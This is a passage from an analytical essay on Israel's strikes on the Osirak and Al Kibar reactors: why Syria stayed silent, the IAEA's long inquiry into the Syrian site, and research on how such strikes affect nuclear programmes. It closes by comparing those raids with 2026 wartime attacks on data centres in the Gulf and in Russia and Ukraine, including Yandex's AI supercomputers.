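Weakness does not explain why Syria said so little. Iraq could not retaliate in 1981 either, yet it took its case to the UN Security Council and won a unanimous condemnation of Israel. Chachko (2018) points out in *The Al-Kibar Strike* that in 2007 the Council held no debate and passed no resolution, few states condemned the raid, and even the Arab world was mostly silent.

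Fear of exposure explains this much better. Iraq had declared Osirak and could invite anyone to inspect the damage. If Syria had asked for a debate, other governments would have wanted to know what Israel had bombed. The same fear explains why Syria demolished the remains of the building and refused to let inspectors in for months. The Israeli theory also assumed that Assad was afraid of the IAEA. But he would have wanted to hide the reactor even if Israel had boasted about destroying it, so his fear does not prove that Israel's silence was necessary.

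The nearest thing to a test of whether Israel's silence prevented retaliation came in April 2008, when American officials published photographs of the reactor and described the Israeli strike. This made denial much harder for Assad, but he neither retaliated nor admitted to building a reactor. Supporters of the Israeli plan can answer that the pressure to respond had faded in the seven months since the strike, as the American officials were counting on. It is just as possible that Assad would not have retaliated in September 2007 even if Israel had announced the raid the next morning.

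Syria also had few allies willing to fight for it. Hezbollah had ended a war with Israel only the year before, and Olmert had gone to Moscow to explain himself. Chachko offers two reasons for the muted response abroad. Syria had plainly broken the rules, with help from North Korea, and many governments did not want to defend Assad's sovereign rights after what he had done in the civil war. The second reason can explain only the reaction to Israel's admission in 2018, because the civil war began more than three years after the raid. In 2007, other governments probably stayed quiet partly because Syria did. They had little reason to be outraged about the bombing of a building that Syria said was unused.

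If Assad hoped to recover territory by negotiating with Israel, he had another, less discussed reason not to start a war. In February 2007 Olmert asked Erdogan, the Turkish prime minister, to find out whether Assad would agree to secret talks with Israel. Assad agreed about two months later, when Olmert was already discussing the strike. Israel and Syria held indirect talks through Turkey in 2008.

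Very little evidence comes from inside the regime. According to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, whom Ynet cites, Assad ran the project with a small group who communicated through sealed envelopes carried by messengers. That leaves few people or papers that could show how he decided. In January 2009 Assad told the German magazine Der Spiegel that Syria could have struck back but would have been walking into an Israeli trap. This fits the weakness explanation best, though if he feared inspectors, he could hardly have told a magazine so. The evidence that has emerged since his fall concerns buildings and uranium, and reveals little about his discussions in September 2007.

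The most likely explanation combines two of these motives. Assad did not attack because he expected to lose, and he did not protest loudly because he had a treaty breach to hide. Israel's silence made both choices easier for him. Olmert could not have known whether Assad would hold back without it, and keeping quiet for a few months was an easy precaution against war.

### The killing of General Suleiman

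On 1 August 2008 a gunman shot dead Brigadier General Muhammad Suleiman at his seaside house near the Syrian port of Tartus. Suleiman was a close adviser to Assad on weapons, and press reports linked him to the reactor project. Israel has not acknowledged killing him. In 2015 the American news site The Intercept published a leaked US intelligence document that attributed the killing to Israeli naval commandos.

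If that is right, Israel followed its narrow raid eleven months later by killing Suleiman, who had helped to run the project. Its motive is uncertain, because he was also reported to handle weapons for Hezbollah. The Iraqi case has a parallel in the unsolved murder of the engineer Yehia al-Meshad in Paris, a year before Israel bombed Osirak. The air raids themselves were still limited, but anyone who cites them as proof that an attacker can destroy one building and stop there should also take the killings into account.

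Suleiman's death also slowed the IAEA's investigation. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, reportedly told the agency's board that September that Syria's answers were late because the agency's contact there had been assassinated. Syria did not retaliate for this killing either. Nobody had claimed responsibility, so Assad could again avoid responding publicly.

### The IAEA's long inquiry

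The IAEA began investigating in 2008, after it received information about the site, and its inspectors visited once, that June. In *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*, Schulte (2010), a former American ambassador to the agency, blamed the Syrian government for the stalemate that followed. He wrote that Syria had buried the reactor and now wanted to bury the investigation too.

Inspectors also wanted to see three other places that they thought were connected with the reactor, but Syria kept them out for years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the IAEA eventually determined that one was for converting uranium or making fuel and another temporarily stored construction material. The third held material on its way to or from the reactor site and was also the one linked to reprocessing. Because Syria kept all three closed, the sceptics of 2008 had no answers about its fuel and plutonium.

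In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, which could have led to sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026). The Council took no action over the reactor. The civil war was already three months old that June, and governments had more urgent disagreements about Syria.

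The war later made the site inaccessible to inspectors. Rebels captured it, and in 2013 Al Jazeera broadcast what it said were pictures from the site, showing Scud missiles and no sign of a nuclear plant. The pictures were poor evidence for Syria's claim that the building had been for missiles, because Syria had stripped and buried the ruins in 2007 and could have brought missiles there at any time afterwards. Islamic State then held the area for several years, and Kurdish-led forces and Assad's army later fought over it.

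The Arms Control Association reports that in 2024 the IAEA took the samples that revealed processed uranium at one of the three connected sites. Assad did not fall until December of that year, so his government had probably let the inspectors in. In June 2025, Grossi took the results to Damascus, where the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access.

### What the new government handed over

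On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a previously undeclared site. Its foreign minister later told Grossi that Syria had "acted on its own initiative", according to Nuclear Engineering International. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a secret deal, brokered by the United States, over Site 99, where Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the reactor project. Israel had been watching the site for two years. Both accounts may be partly true, since Syria could have come forward willingly because it knew that others had already found the site.

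Axios and the IAEA also describe the material differently. An American official told Axios that it included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, whereas the IAEA reported uranium metal. Ynet notes that the agency did not say in its report whether the declared site is Site 99. The official may have been describing another store, or may have described the material imprecisely.

Grossi visited the declared site on 18 August. Inspectors had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and they found boxes scattered everywhere, according to *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on the Associated Press. The inspectors installed cameras. The next day the IAEA visited two other locations and found no nuclear material or equipment, Al-Monitor reports.

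This was the 73-tonne stockpile of uranium metal. Okaz's *تقرير سري لـ«الذرية»: بنية دير الزور السورية تتوافق مع مفاعل نووي*, from a Saudi newspaper, adds that the 55 tonnes of fuel consisted of 8,808 rods. That allows a rough check on what they were for:

55,000 kilograms ÷ 8,808 rods ≈ 6.2 kilograms per rod

8,808 rods ÷ 843 fuel channels ≈ 10.4 rods per channel

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon takes about 8,000 rods, also of about 6.2 kilograms each, and operators load ten into each channel. If Syria planned to do the same, it needed 8,430 rods to fill its channels and had 378 to spare. These figures are rounded, and the IAEA's channel count is an estimate. Still, the match makes it unlikely that the rods were made for anything other than a copy of the Yongbyon reactor.

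The other 18 tonnes, about a quarter of the total, were scrap and waste. This fits the IAEA's finding that Syria made the fuel itself, since making fuel leaves offcuts and rejects. It is less clear when Syria made the rods. If it was still making them after September 2007, some of the nuclear work continued after Israel destroyed the reactor.

Inspectors have not reported a second reactor or any sign of enrichment. The sites the IAEA has described all served the reactor that Israel destroyed, and the agency told its members on 1 September 2026 that it had resolved its outstanding questions. Eight days later the board ended the case by consensus. The resolution, which four Arab states proposed, encouraged Syria to keep excavating the reactor site and noted that Syria was still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

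Murphy reports that the IAEA still called the building "very likely" a reactor, the phrase it used in 2011, while other press reports treat the matter as settled. Now that the fuel has been found, little doubt remains. It is less certain that the reactor was meant for weapons, though Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, considers the uranium store a likely part of an illicit weapons programme.

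The uranium remains in Syria. The new government says it will keep the uranium in national custody, according to The National (2026), and Israel has told Washington that it will not accept the material staying where it is. Grossi regards the choice as Syria's, provided the agency knows where every gram is.

### What the silence cost

Nineteen years passed between the raid and the IAEA's findings of September 2026. Syria is mostly to blame for the delay because it destroyed the evidence and shut inspectors out. Israel also contributed by withholding what it knew from the IAEA before and after the strike.

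The delay left 73 tonnes of uranium metal hidden in a country at war. After a reactor is bombed, inspectors still have to account for its fuel, and only the attacked state can easily show them where it is. Iraq let the IAEA count its French fuel within about five months of the Osirak raid. Iran has not done so since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Before those strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and more than a year later it could not say how much was left, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. Syria's natural uranium was much less dangerous, so not knowing where it was mattered less.

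North Korea may have gained the most from the delay. In *Syria*, a British statement to the IAEA's board, Farrey (2026) supported closing the case but asked for more information about where the material came from. In *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, Pescali (2026) argued in December that the agency had closed the legal file without explaining the North Korean suppliers. A UN panel of experts used to investigate North Korea's illegal trade, but Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, more than two years before Syria revealed the fuel.

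The silence also made the Syrian strike hard to use as a legal precedent. For a practice to become part of customary international law, states have to follow it in the belief that the law allows it. Israel defended the Osirak raid at the Security Council as self-defence, but it gave no legal justification for the Syrian strike, either in 2007 or when it later admitted carrying it out. Some lawyers took this to mean that Israel doubted it had a case. Chachko thinks the Israeli accounts published in 2018 show otherwise, since ministers kept quiet mainly to avoid a war. But they still did not say why they thought the strike was lawful. Governments that did not protest in 2007 may have approved of the raid, or they may have been relieved that they were not asked about it.

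## What the two strikes share and why their results differ

In both Iraq and Syria, Israel destroyed a single reactor shortly before it could start up, and neither country retaliated. The two cases differ in most other respects.

| | Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of construction | Nearly finished; Israel expected start-up within months | Nearly finished; only the fuel remained to be loaded |
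| Foreign supplier | France, with hot cells from Italy | North Korea |
| Legal status of the reactor | Declared and under IAEA inspection | Undeclared, in breach of Syria's obligations |
| Publicity | Israel announced the raid the next day | No official Israeli statement until 2018; American photographs in April 2008 |
| The victim's other wars | War with Iran since September 1980 | None at the time; civil war from March 2011 |
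| Israel's relative strength | Far stronger air force; Iraqi missiles could not reach Israel | Far stronger air force; Syrian missiles could reach Israeli cities |
| Military retaliation | None | None |
| Nuclear programme ten years on | Large secret enrichment effort, which the Gulf War had stopped short of a bomb | No known second reactor or enrichment; uranium metal still hidden |

### Silence and retaliation

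Iraq did not retaliate even after a public attack, so Israel's silence in 2007 cannot be the whole reason Syria held back. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, while Israel almost certainly did, and neither could have won the war that a serious reply would have started. They also had no ally willing to fight Israel over a reactor. According to Fuhrmann, when Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in revenge for Osirak, it asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, and neither was interested.

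Silence may still have mattered more in 2007, because Israel could not count on distance or another war to restrain Syria, its neighbour. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists all-out war among the risks of bombing an enemy's reactor, "particularly if there is a common border". The two cases differ in too many ways to settle the question.

Israel made its limited aims clear both times, in public under Begin and reportedly in Olmert's private message to Assad.

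### Why Iraq carried on and Syria apparently did not

The nuclear outcomes are harder to explain. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Osirak raid triggered a secret weapons programme, and Reiter suspects that it strengthened Saddam's desire for a bomb. Nobody has shown that the Al Kibar raid had either effect in Syria.

Iraq had more money than Syria, which had much less oil to sell. Osirak alone cost Iraq about $300 million, by Ford's figure, and Iraq later spent more than three times as much on enriching uranium. But it found the money during a ruinous war with Iran, so its spending reflects how badly Saddam wanted a bomb as well as what he could afford.

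Both countries also kept most of their trained staff. Ford reports that some Iraqi scientists studying abroad refused to go home and that the fear of assassination slowed the work of others. He also repeats Khidhir Hamza's estimate that Iraq had 12,000 scientists and technicians working on a weapon within six years of the raid. That is probably too high, since even the more common figure of 7,000 is doubtful. Syria had people who could make reactor fuel, because they had produced what looks like a complete first load. Their skills were less useful after the raid because they had no reactor to put the fuel rods in, whereas Iraq's physicists could switch to an enrichment method they had read about in American publications.

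It is hard to attribute the different results to Saddam wanting a bomb more than Assad did, because the main evidence that he did is how each leader responded to the raid, which is what needs explaining. Before the raids, Assad looks like the more determined of the two. Syria had spent about six years building an illegal reactor in a disguised building, while Iraq's weapons work was disorganised and its reactor was open to inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer also argues in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, that Osirak was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience for a later reactor outside inspection. If commitment before the raid had determined the outcome, Syria would have been more likely than Iraq to start again.

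Her brief offers a more general hypothesis about how strikes affect nuclear programmes. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may give up, because rebuilding costs too much and few suppliers will sell to it. A country that can already produce its own bomb material may speed up its programme. Countries in between could do either. Iraq and Syria do not fit this very well. Syria was further along, with its own fuel plant and a nearly finished reactor, but it seems to have stopped, while Iraq, which had bought its reactor and fuel from France, continued.

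Her point about suppliers fits Syria better. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argue in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* that a strike can put off foreign suppliers by stigmatising the programme, citing France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981. That example is slightly oversimplified, because France and Iraq discussed rebuilding Osirak before the talks broke down. But Iraq did lose its supplier, and it carried on because it had found a method it could pursue largely by itself. Syria depended on North Korea for the design of its reactor. By April 2008 the United States had made North Korea's role public, and a second reactor would have been much harder to hide.

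The legal status of the two reactors probably also mattered. Iraq had declared Osirak, so the raid made it the injured party. Braut-Hegghammer warns in a brief that an attack can create "a false sense of security" abroad, and Iraq is the clearest case. The raid on Al Kibar left Syria under suspicion, and any new construction in the desert would have attracted attention. This restrained Syria less than it might seem, because it could still keep inspectors out.

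The civil war only partly explains why Syria did not start a new programme after the raid. It began in March 2011, three and a half years later, and Saddam had ordered a new programme within about three months of the Osirak strike, so Assad had time to do the same. The war helps to explain why he did not try later, when he was losing control of much of the country. The National Interest's *Did the Israeli Air Force Stop Syria From Getting Nuclear Weapons?* considers what would have happened if Israel had left the reactor alone. By the time Islamic State took the site in 2014, Syria would presumably have made some plutonium and trained a group of specialists, and some of these people and materials might have ended up with rebel groups. The article adds that the government would probably have defended a working reactor harder than it defended the ruins.

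The most likely explanation for Syria's nuclear inactivity in the first few years after the strike is that it had lost its supplier and was under suspicion. After 2011, the war alone would have been enough to explain it. Iraq is a reason for caution about concluding that Syria was inactive, because in 1986, five years after the Osirak raid, an outsider would have seen little sign of Iraq's programme either. The evidence on Syria is better, because the new government has opened sites to inspectors, but it also includes 73 tonnes of uranium metal that Assad's government kept for unclear reasons.

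### What studies of many attacks add

After the raid on Al Kibar, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected all the attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 that they could identify, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered an attack and decided against it. They published one study of why governments attack and another of what the attacks achieve.

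*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000. It found that governments were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or to consider doing so, if they had already fought that country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

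In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, which measures how far chance could move it, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The rerun confirms the calculation but cannot show that the list of cases is complete. If a government secretly considered an attack and dropped it, the case is missing unless somebody later talked or opened an archive.

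Their finding about deterrence is harder to accept, partly because Fuhrmann's later work conflicts with it. In his account, the United States did not attack China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, or North Korea's in the 1990s, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India gave up its plan to bomb Kahuta partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". One way to reconcile the two is that a frightened government plans an attack whatever the risks and weighs them only when deciding whether to carry it out. Another is that there have been too few attacks for a statistical test to detect the effect.

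*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks that governments carried out between 1942 and 2007 to delay the development of a nuclear weapon. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The peacetime half of this result rests on Osirak and Al Kibar, which by Fuhrmann and Kreps's count had been the only two peacetime strikes since 1941. Their "modest" delay is therefore a careful reading of the same two cases, not separate evidence about them. The other 14 attacks are not independent of one another either, since the Allies attacked the same Norwegian heavy-water plant several times and Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr. They are most useful for showing how often bombing fails even when the attacker is already at war and has no need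 to hold back.

One attack falls between wartime and peacetime strikes. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an Iraqi enrichment site that the Gulf War had left largely intact, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment work. But Iraq had already lost a war and had inspectors in the country, so this is weak evidence about what a strike can do without a prior defeat or inspections.

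A more serious problem is that attackers choose easy targets. Fuhrmann's list of attacks that governments considered and abandoned is much longer than the list of peacetime raids. Kennedy's officials discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons against China's programme but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the 1994 North Korean crisis, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme, but it reached a diplomatic deal.

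These targets were harder than Osirak and Al Kibar, because either the country could fight back much more effectively or the attacker could not do the job alone. Governments mostly did not attack them, so the record of completed strikes makes such attacks look safer and more effective than they would be against an average target. This bias is partly offset because governments attack the programmes that frighten them most, and a ruler as determined as Saddam is more likely than most to start again. That affects how long a strike appears to delay a programme, but does little to correct the impression that a strike is unlikely to start a war.

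### Whether such a strike works only once

Ford concluded in 2004 that the Osirak raid gave Israel a one-time benefit, because other governments would disperse and harden their plants. He expected a later strike to delay a nuclear program by months rather than years, unless the attacker followed it with more strikes. He cites the military historian Eliot Cohen, who said in the early 1990s that the days of raids "on a single, easily located, and above-surface nuclear facility" were over.

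Three years after Ford wrote, Israel destroyed a single above-ground reactor in Syria. Al Kibar was hard to find, so Cohen was partly right, but the raid seems to have given Israel more time than the Osirak strike did. Syria had evidently learned to hide its reactor but could not disperse it, so Ford's prediction holds much better for countries that enrich uranium.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argued similarly in 2012 that Iran's programme was far more diffuse than Iraq's or Syria's, might include secret plants, and had the trained people to rebuild quickly. When Israel and the United States attacked several Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Israel and Iran traded deadly strikes for days, according to Brookings' *Israel strikes Iran. What happens next?* Early intelligence reports cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*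 (2025) estimated that the attacks delayed the programme by several months or, at best, a few years.

Ford advised planning follow-up strikes in advance, with clear triggers for launching them, and offering the target government incentives to stop. Follow-up strikes might well delay a programme for longer, but they would also abandon the limited aims that made the Osirak raid bearable for Saddam, who could no longer have assumed that the attack was over. Israel has never treated the raids as one-offs. When it admitted the Syrian strike in March 2018, Netanyahu said that its policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies remained consistent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*.

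### Two raids and two receptions

After the Osirak raid, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and the United States delayed a delivery of aircraft to it. Chachko reports that the IAEA's director general told the Council that Israel had attacked the agency's whole system of safeguards. An early draft at the IAEA called for removing Israel from the agency, until the American delegation objected that this would greatly harm the agency and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt, which had made peace with Israel two years earlier, was especially embarrassed because the raid came three days after Begin met President Sadat. It called off joint talks on trade and agriculture.

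The 2007 strike drew almost no comparable protest. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, said the following year that the silence showed a degree of tacit approval (Defense Daily, *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*). Some governments probably did approve, but Syria's own silence explains the lack of protest at least as well.

The suppliers also differed. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor and killed a French technician, and France was a permanent member of the Security Council with a contract to protect. North Korea, which supplied the Syrian reactor, was already under UN sanctions for its own nuclear test and could hardly complain about the loss of an illegal reactor.

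Chachko thinks the change may matter legally. She does not treat other governments' silence as consent, but she suggests that Israel's claim of a last chance to stop an existential threat was more plausible for the secret reactor in neighboring Syria than for the declared one in more distant Iraq. Fuhrmann also cites a rule against attacking nuclear plants in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. That rule covers power stations whose destruction could release dangerous radiation, and neither of these reactors was a power station or had started running.

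Kreps and Fuhrmann observe that strikes have worked best when the attacker moved well before a nuclear threat was imminent, but that these early strikes are also the hardest to justify and the most likely to attract censure. Osirak fits this pattern, but Al Kibar does not, because Israel escaped censure even though Syria was still well over a year from a bomb. An early strike may do the attacker little diplomatic harm if the target is illegal and its owner would rather not discuss it.

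### When a strike stayed narrow, and when it delayed a bomb

The two Israeli raids stayed narrow under these conditions:

- The victim had no nuclear weapons and no ally ready to fight for it, and it could not hurt Israel without inviting something much worse.
- The ruler could afford the loss. Saddam and Assad both wanted their reactors, but neither needed one to stay in power.
- The reactor had not started up, so the bombs did not spread radioactive material over the victim's cities or its neighbours.
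- Israel bombed one nuclear site, went home and made clear, publicly or privately, that it wanted nothing else.
- The victim had its own reason to let the matter drop. Iraq was busy with Iran, and Syria had a breach of its treaty obligations to hide.

No government has carried out such a strike in peacetime against a country that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann records that some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s and that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China in 1969, but neither attack took place.

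A narrow strike delayed a bomb under different conditions:

- The whole programme, or the fastest part of it, depended on one facility that would take years to replace, and the attacker knew where it was.
- The attack came well before the victim had enough material for a weapon.
- No foreign supplier replaced what the attacker had destroyed.
- The victim had no other route to bomb material that it could follow by itself.

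Syria seems to have met all four conditions. Iraq did not meet the last, so the raid could delay its bomb but not prevent it.

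## Data centres hit in the wars of 2026

Nobody has yet struck an AI project the way Israel struck Osirak and Al Kibar. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when Iran damaged data centres in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Data centres house computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, and some also train AI models.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

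The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. In early March its drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

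The same month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that sites in the region linked to 18 American technology and AI firms were legitimate targets. 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese report, names Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft among them. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times later described the data centres as part of a "Western military footprint" (*Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*). Neither statement accused the companies of building something that Iran had to stop.

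AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres kept apart so that one accident should not disable two zones. If each zone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, two particular zones would fail together about once in a million months. In a war the failures are not independent, because an attacker who has a reason to hit one Amazon site usually has the same reason to hit the next. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS said that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

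AWS had started advising customers to leave after the first strike, and most had moved by the time the second Bahraini zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Its UAE notice, reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, gives no reopening date or figure for the data lost.

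The computing in Bahrain will therefore have been unavailable for most of a year, but that is a poor guide to how long repairs take, because AWS had little reason to hurry back to a place that Iran could strike again. In October Iran's security chief was still threatening the Gulf's data centres and undersea cables if the fighting resumed, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

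The March outages disrupted some banks, which harmed people who had nothing to do with the war. The harm would have spread further if customers had not been able to move their applications elsewhere. According to Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, many were already running them from other parts of the world.

It is difficult to say whether anyone struck an Iranian data centre in retaliation, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and such a raid would have been part of that campaign. The Emirati response that became public was a change to the country's building plans.

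### The Stargate campus

In April Iran's armed forces threatened a larger site, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati firm G42 is building the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies as the first phase of a campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts. Iran released a video with a map of the supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, and four of them said the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase should still go ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*.

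The Tehran newspaper exaggerated when it claimed that Iran had forced the UAE to "dismantle" its plans. G42 says work is on schedule, and Reuters could not establish how close the new design was to being final. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The war may be only part of the reason it had not signed. Still, attacks on buildings belonging to others have led the UAE to consider scattering and burying its computers, as Ford expected governments to do with nuclear plants.

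### Kyiv, then Yandex

Russia struck Ukrainian data centres first, in attacks on Kyiv that EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* dates to late September. Two weeks later, Ukrainian drones began hitting data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* and The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* describe the damage.

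| Date (2026) | Site | Effect on the site | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Parkovy, Kyiv | Closed completely on 1 October | Not reported |
| 25–26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Not reported | Some television channels lost their signal |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; all operations stopped | Trouble at Russian Railways, a mobile operator, news and property sites |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action | Some Yandex services interrupted |
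| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | All operations stopped | Over 80 services disrupted; failures in banking apps and shops |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to an unfinished complex | Users reported problems, which the bank denied |

The table contains less about the Ukrainian side because less information is public. One Russian attack briefly cut off internet access for 100,000 households, and Ukraine's digital minister said the country was moving its digital infrastructure underground (The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*).

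In Russia the disruption grew with each strike. After the first, Yandex's main consumer services kept working, and the disruption mostly affected companies that rented its servers. After the third, Russians had trouble using maps, taxis, food delivery, email and payments. Outages reached Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, and a pizza chain could not take orders even from customers in its restaurants. The Vladimir strike also damaged local substations, and parts of the city lost electricity, heating and water. By that Sunday morning crews had restored heat and water and about 80 per cent of the power.

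Yandex's services recovered much faster than its data centres. On 11 October, the day of the third strike, Yandex was bringing back search, maps and email, though customers could not yet access their money in Yandex Pay (Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026)). The Russian technology site iXBT reported that by 30 October every service was available with its key functions. The Russian government had helped find reserve sites. Rebuilding the data centres and buying new equipment could take up to six months if there were no more attacks, according to an estimate in Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026).

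On 10 November Yandex said it had restored about 97 per cent of its cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost (The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026)). TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives the loss as 2.84 per cent. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing, so Yandex has made backups the default for new virtual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has also opened a new cloud zone without saying where it is. Some Russian businesses looked for servers in Kazakhstan.

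In this case Ukraine did retaliate in kind. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim the Yandex strikes outright, but on the day of the first one he said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion". Ukraine went on to hit more data centres than Russia had. By TechRadar's count, about five data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the social-media company VK had been hit by the end of October.

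### Yandex's supercomputers

The strikes on Yandex come closest to an attack on an AI project, because two of the sites held the three supercomputers the company uses to train its models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. UA.News reported a fear that Ukraine had knocked out all three. Martin wrote on 16 October that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI, because Russia could not easily replace the American chips.

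Ten days later Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). Only the company has said so, and it had customers and shareholders to reassure. But it had already admitted that some modules were disabled, and two weeks later it admitted losing data, so it was not denying all damage. If the statement is true, the outcome resembles that of Israel's raid on Osirak, where the bombs wrecked the building but missed the French fuel.

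On 26 October Yandex was still setting up the three undamaged machines at their new sites, so it had been unable to use any of them for at least two weeks.

Yandex could move them because they are small by current standards. They date from 2020 and 2021, and ServerNews, a Russian trade site, gives their places in the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest computers as 101st, 134th and 161st. TechRadar puts Galushkin's peak speed at 20.64 petaflops, or 20,640 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). Its Nvidia A100 chips can each manage up to about 19.5 teraflops on this kind of calculation:

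20,640 teraflops ÷ 19.5 teraflops per chip ≈ 1,060 chips

At eight chips and up to 6.5 kilowatts per server, that is about 130 servers drawing less than 1 megawatt. The supercomputer accounted for about 2 per cent of the Vladimir data centre's capacity of roughly 40 to 50 megawatts. Nearly everything else there was ordinary computing for Yandex and its customers. Yandex also ran the three machines independently, according to a source quoted in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), so it could put them in different places. Stargate UAE's first phase is designed to use about a thousand times as much power as Galushkin.

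Sberbank's complex at Balakovo may have been the more important AI target. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* cites a Russian newspaper's report that the complex would house a new supercomputer worth 500 billion roubles, about $6 billion at the October exchange rate. Cost estimates for the complex itself range from 30 billion to 122 billion roubles, and completion dates from 2027 to 2030, possibly because some cover only the first phase. Like Israel in 1981 and 2007, Ukraine hit a site before it was finished. But Sberbank said its systems were running normally, and Ukrainian officials did not comment on the strike or give AI as a reason for it.

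### Why neither was a single-facility strike

All these attacks came during open war. In 2007 Israel had to worry that one raid might start a war with Syria, whereas Iran was already under bombardment and Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2022. A strike on a data centre could escalate those wars but not start them, so the Gulf and Russian cases are weak evidence on whether a government at peace would hold back from retaliating after losing an AI cluster.

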